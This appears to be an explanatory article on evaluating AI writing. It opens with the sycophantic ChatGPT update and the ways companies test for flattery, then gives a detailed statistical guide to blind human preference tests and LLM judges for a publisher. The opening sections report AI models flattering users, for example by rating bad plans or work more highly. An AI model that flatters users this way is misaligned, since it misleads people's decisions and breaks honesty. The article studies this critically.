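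Complaints are a weaker check on flattery than on most other faults. A programmer notices when code fails, but someone who opens a soggy cereal café after hearing that the idea has potential may blame the location if the business fails. The people who complained in April had recognised the flattery, and those it had persuaded had no reason to complain. Complaints also pushed OpenAI in opposite directions within four months, first towards a franker model and then towards a warmer one, presumably because the two groups of users had different preferences.

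Letting users choose a personality is a reasonable response to that kind of disagreement because, as OpenAI observed in April 2025, a single default can't suit 500 million people. But this choice only settles questions of taste. A user who picks "friendly" wants a warmer tone and probably doesn't want the model to rate a bad business plan more highly.

### How companies measure flattery and writing

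Flattery is the easier of the two to test. An evaluator can show a model the same short story twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the scores. If the model gives the story 8 out of 10 as the user's work and 6 as a stranger's, it has flattered the user by two points. The evaluator doesn't have to decide what score the story deserves. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and some experts were astonished that OpenAI didn't have one ready three years later. OpenAI had begun work on such tests before the April update and sped it up afterwards.

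OpenAI has also published figures on the people most likely to be harmed. After launching GPT-5, it analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. The figures don't show how often the model flattered these users or whether it made their condition worse.

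Companies offer less evidence about writing quality. In its announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta recommended the model for creative writing but cited no test of its writing. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said that the newer models had "stronger support for creative ideation" and justified the decision by noting that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. This shift in usage is weak evidence that people preferred the new model's ideas, because many users keep the default, as many Claude Code users did.

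## How can a small team run a subjective test worth believing?

AI companies publish little evidence about how well their models write, so an organisation that depends on that writing has to run its own test. Suppose a small publisher uses an AI model to draft book descriptions for back covers and online shops, and an editor revises each draft. The publisher wants to know whether to switch to a newer model.

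### Before anyone reads a draft

Before running the test, the publisher should write down which results would make it switch models. It might switch if readers prefer the new model's drafts by more than chance would explain, and if an editor finds no more factual errors in them than in the current model's. If it decides after seeing the results, it can usually find some measure on which its favourite won.

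The plan should also settle details that seem minor, such as how to count ties. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) reports preregistered blind evaluations in which the main generator won 65% of comparisons when ties were left out, as planned, and 60.5% when each tie counted as half a win. Both methods are reasonable, but someone who sees both results before choosing will be tempted by the more flattering one. The researchers also waited until all the votes were in before looking at any results. A team that checks its results five times as votes come in, and stops at the first significant one, will find a difference between two equally good models about 14% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

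For each prompt, the publisher's staff write a brief on one book, giving a summary, the genre and the intended readers. The publisher lists its recent and forthcoming books and draws 150 at random before generating any drafts, so that nobody can pick the books on which one model happened to do well. Forthcoming books are the better test, because published descriptions of older ones may be in a model's training data. The publisher should also take only one book from each series, because a dozen novels about the same detective could skew the result. Jung and colleagues found similar repetition in Arena's requests, which included 205 versions of a question about the number of r's in "strawberry".

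The publisher cares more about its next books than about these 150. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces statistical guidance that separates a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second is less certain, because a different sample of questions could have given a different result. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the set itself but not on the wider range of questions.

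The publisher then gives every model the same briefs, with the settings staff would use in practice, and keeps each model's first draft for each brief. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, warns against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) to get steadier results, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can even make the scores noisier. Finally, the publisher converts all the drafts to plain text, removes the models' names and uses software to place each model's draft on the left for half of the votes, in random order.

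### Judges and questions

A book description is supposed to make people want the book, so the judges should be people who buy that kind of book. The publisher recruits 30 readers from its mailing list and gives each of them 15 pairs of descriptions in genres they read. These readers already like its books, so they may not represent people who have never heard of the publisher.

Their preferences are also only a substitute for sales, which are hard to test directly. If 2% of visitors to a book's web page buy the book, a test needs about 21,000 visitors for each version to show that a better description raises this to 2.4%.

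Readers who don't know a book can't tell whether its description invents a character or gives away the ending. An editor who knows the book should check both drafts for these errors, again without knowing which model wrote each one.

The main question should be specific, such as "Which description makes you want to read this book more?" The practitioner's guide by Itzhak and colleagues suggests drawing criteria from descriptions or surveys of the people the model is meant to serve. Readers can choose the left draft, the right draft or a tie. A separate question asks which drafts are good enough to print, with "neither" as an option, equivalent to Arena's "both are bad". Chen and colleagues recommend asking about preference and acceptability separately, because a reader who rejects both drafts can still say which is better.

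Readers should also give a short reason and quote the words that influenced them. If many of them complain that the new model's drafts all begin with a question, the publisher can instruct the model to avoid this, then test again.

A few practice pairs help readers get used to the questions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants practised on five questions with sample answers that already had ratings. Showing the ratings makes sense when judges mark answers against a reference, but the publisher shouldn't tell its readers which practice draft is better, because that would teach them its editors' taste.

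The publisher can also slip in control pairs whose expected result it knows, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does in its tests of models. One kind has two drafts by the same model, so neither side should win consistently. Another has a deliberately damaged draft, which should lose. Readers who miss the damage are probably not reading carefully.

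### How many comparisons?

Ten comparisons are far too few. If readers would prefer the new model's draft 60% of the time in the long run, the new model has a 63% chance of winning a ten-comparison test, a 20% chance of tying and a 17% chance of losing, in which case the publisher would pick the worse model.

To plan a larger test, the publisher has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and how reliably it wants to detect it. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the test's power, and often aim for 80%. Telling a 60% win rate from 50% with this power takes:

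[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194 independent comparisons

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.5 and √(0.6 × 0.4) are the standard deviations of a single vote when the true win rate is 50% and 60%, and 0.1 is the difference between those rates.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler approximation of the number of votes needed for 90% power, 2.63 divided by the square of the difference. Both calculations leave out ties, so a test with many ties needs more votes.

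| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,052 |
| 60% | 194 | 263 |
| 65% | 85 | 117 |
| 70% | 47 | 66 |

About 50 comparisons are enough if only a large difference would justify switching.

Lee recommends first estimating the difference with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the full test needs about 731 votes. But the pilot's 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be 66 votes or many thousands. A pilot is good for finding confusing instructions, but it is safer to base the sample size on the smallest difference that matters to the publisher.

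Finding no significant difference in the full test doesn't show that the models are equally good. If the test was too small to detect the difference of interest, Lee advises calling it underpowered.

### Why 450 votes count for fewer

With three readers for each of 150 books, the publisher collects 450 votes, but they are not independent. If the new model opens one description with a wonderful line, all three readers may choose it for that reason. Their votes are good evidence about that description, but weaker evidence about how the model will do on the next book than three votes on different books would be. Similarly, a reader who dislikes the new model's style may vote against it 15 times.

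A rough formula shows how much this matters:

effective votes = votes / [1 + (votes per book − 1) × b + (votes per reader − 1) × r]

Here b is the correlation between votes on the same book, and r is the correlation between votes by the same reader. General readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* had kappas of about 0.1, which is a reasonable guess for b. If r is 0.05, the publisher's 450 votes are worth 450 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.7), or about 237 independent votes, which is still more than 194. If 90 readers judged five pairs each, the 450 votes would be worth about 321.

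Spreading the votes over many books and readers is therefore better for estimating a win rate. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that collecting more responses per item can also be efficient when the measure compares the whole spread of opinions. A publisher that wanted to know which descriptions divide readers would need more votes on each book.

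After the test, the publisher can replace these guesses with clustered standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty from the votes themselves. It scores a vote for the new model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a vote for the current model as 0, then subtracts the average score from each. The version in Miller's guide, written for votes grouped by book, amounts to:

clustered standard error = √[sum over books of (total of the book's deviations)²] / number of votes

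Suppose the average is 0.58 and all three readers of one book choose the new model. Each vote is 0.42 above the average, so the book adds (3 × 0.42)² = 1.59 to the sum. Three independent votes would have added 3 × 0.42² = 0.53. When readers of the same book disagree, their deviations partly cancel and the book adds less.

The correction can triple the standard error, as Miller found on a reading test with several questions about each passage. The publisher has to group its votes by reader as well as by book. Statistical software can handle two groupings at once. Chen and colleagues used two for Arena's votes, and their main standard error was 0.18 when they grouped votes by pair of models and by week, but only 0.07 by pair alone.

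Suppose readers choose the new model 234 times and the current model 162 times, with 54 ties. Counting ties as half a win each, the new model's win rate is 58%. Treating all 450 votes as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 62%. If the correlations are as guessed, the correct interval is 52% to 64%. The new model meets the first condition for switching, though its advantage could be slight.

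### Could a model do the judging next time?

At three minutes a pair, the 450 votes take more than 22 hours of reading. The publisher may want a model judge for its next test, and it can use the votes it already has to check whether that would work.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model can replace one of several human judges. The software draws many random samples of items, with three human verdicts on each, and measures how well the judges agree beyond chance. It then replaces one human verdict on each item with the model's and measures agreement again. The model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of 10% or more, at the 5% significance level. For example, if human agreement is 0.30, disagreement is 0.70. A 10% rise would bring disagreement to 0.77, so agreement must stay above 0.23.

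About 100 items are often enough. The earlier version, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), required the same people to judge every item, but the publisher's readers don't all judge every item.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or in 95 with the best prompting method for each. None passed on a dataset about persuasion, which is a concern for a publisher trying to persuade people to buy books.

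A pass may also mean little for this kind of work. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even a judge that answers at random can pass. If the publisher's readers agree with each other as little as the general readers of literary passages did, the test can't show that a model may replace them.

Another approach is to keep the model judge and correct for its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

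corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + c − 1) / (n + c − 1)

Here n is how often the judge agrees with readers who prefer the new model, and c is how often it agrees with readers who prefer the current one. Suppose the judge picks the new model in 70% of pairs, n is 0.85 and c is 0.55. The corrected win rate is then (0.70 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.55 − 1), or 62.5%.

But estimating n and c also takes human votes. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it took about 200 votes to get an interval less than 10 points wide. The publisher could instead use those votes to estimate the win rate directly. By Lee and colleagues' formula, in an even contest the correction is more precise than the direct estimate only if the judge agrees with people more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges they tried on Arena's votes was accurate enough,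 though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The best zero-shot judge in *LitBench* agreed with Reddit's votes on stories 73% of the time.

Correcting for a judge's errors can also make a comparison less accurate if the judge is better at assessing one model than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers, where Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them widened that gap to 33 points. The error rates from this test may therefore not apply to the next model, so the publisher would have to collect new human votes.

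A weak LLM judge may still save some work if the publisher uses its verdicts to refine the human results rather than replace them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that the judge doesn't need to agree closely with people for this to help. By the standard formula, a judge that agrees with readers 73% of the time could cut the number of human votes needed by about 21% at best. For a small publisher, that may not be worth the extra complexity.

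### Comparing results from different months

The publisher will probably want to test another model in six months. By then, readers may have become stricter about what is good enough to print, just as Arena's voters became stricter in their judgments.

To measure this, the publisher can save some of the current model's drafts and include them in later tests. Suppose readers accept 75% of a new model's drafts and 68% of the saved ones in March. In September, they accept 72% of a third model's drafts and 58% of the saved ones. Readers have become 10 points harsher on the same drafts, so the third model's adjusted score is 82%, compared with 75% for the new model tested in March. The adjustment has a margin of error of about 11 points either way if readers give 150 verdicts on the saved drafts each time, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

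Chen and colleagues suggest keeping frozen models in an evaluation for this purpose. They point out that saved responses to fixed prompts are a stricter reference, since even a frozen model's results depend on the prompts. Saved drafts also remain available if the company retires the model. The publisher should also report the unadjusted 72%, because that is how often today's readers find the drafts acceptable.

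Preferences are easier to compare over time, because what Arena's voters preferred barely changed in 2024. The publisher can test each new candidate against the same frozen model. If one candidate beats the frozen model 58% of the time in March and another beats it 65% of the time in September, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the September candidate would beat the March one about 57% of the time.

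### Reporting the result

Researchers often leave out details readers need to judge such a test. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-generated texts. Only about half included the guidelines for the judges, and very few explained the sample size or reported statistical confidence.

The publisher can fit the essentials into a short table. The results here are invented:

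| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 150 books drawn at random, 30 readers, 450 votes |
| Preferences | 234 for the new model, 162 for the current model, 54 ties |
| Win rate | 58%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 64%, clustered by book and reader |
| Agreement between readers | Kappa of 0.10 |
| Good enough to print | 75% of the new model's drafts, 68% of the current model's |
| Editors' check | Factual errors in 9 of the new model's drafts and 11 of the current model's |

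The report should also include the questions, the decision rule and any changes to the plan. A publisher that used a model judge should state how often the judge agreed with people on each model's drafts, as Fiedler recommends.

Readers and editors need separate rows because they judged different things. A combined score could hide an attractive description that gets the plot wrong.

The publisher may also want results for each genre. With five genres and 30 books in each, the interval for a single genre would be about 13 points either way. If the models were equally good in every genre, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one genre showed a significant difference. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can correct for multiple comparisons and calculate clustered errors and sample sizes.

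Examples help people understand what a 58% win rate means, but the publisher should choose them by a stated rule. It could print both drafts for five books drawn at random, with the readers' reasons, and add each model's clearest win.
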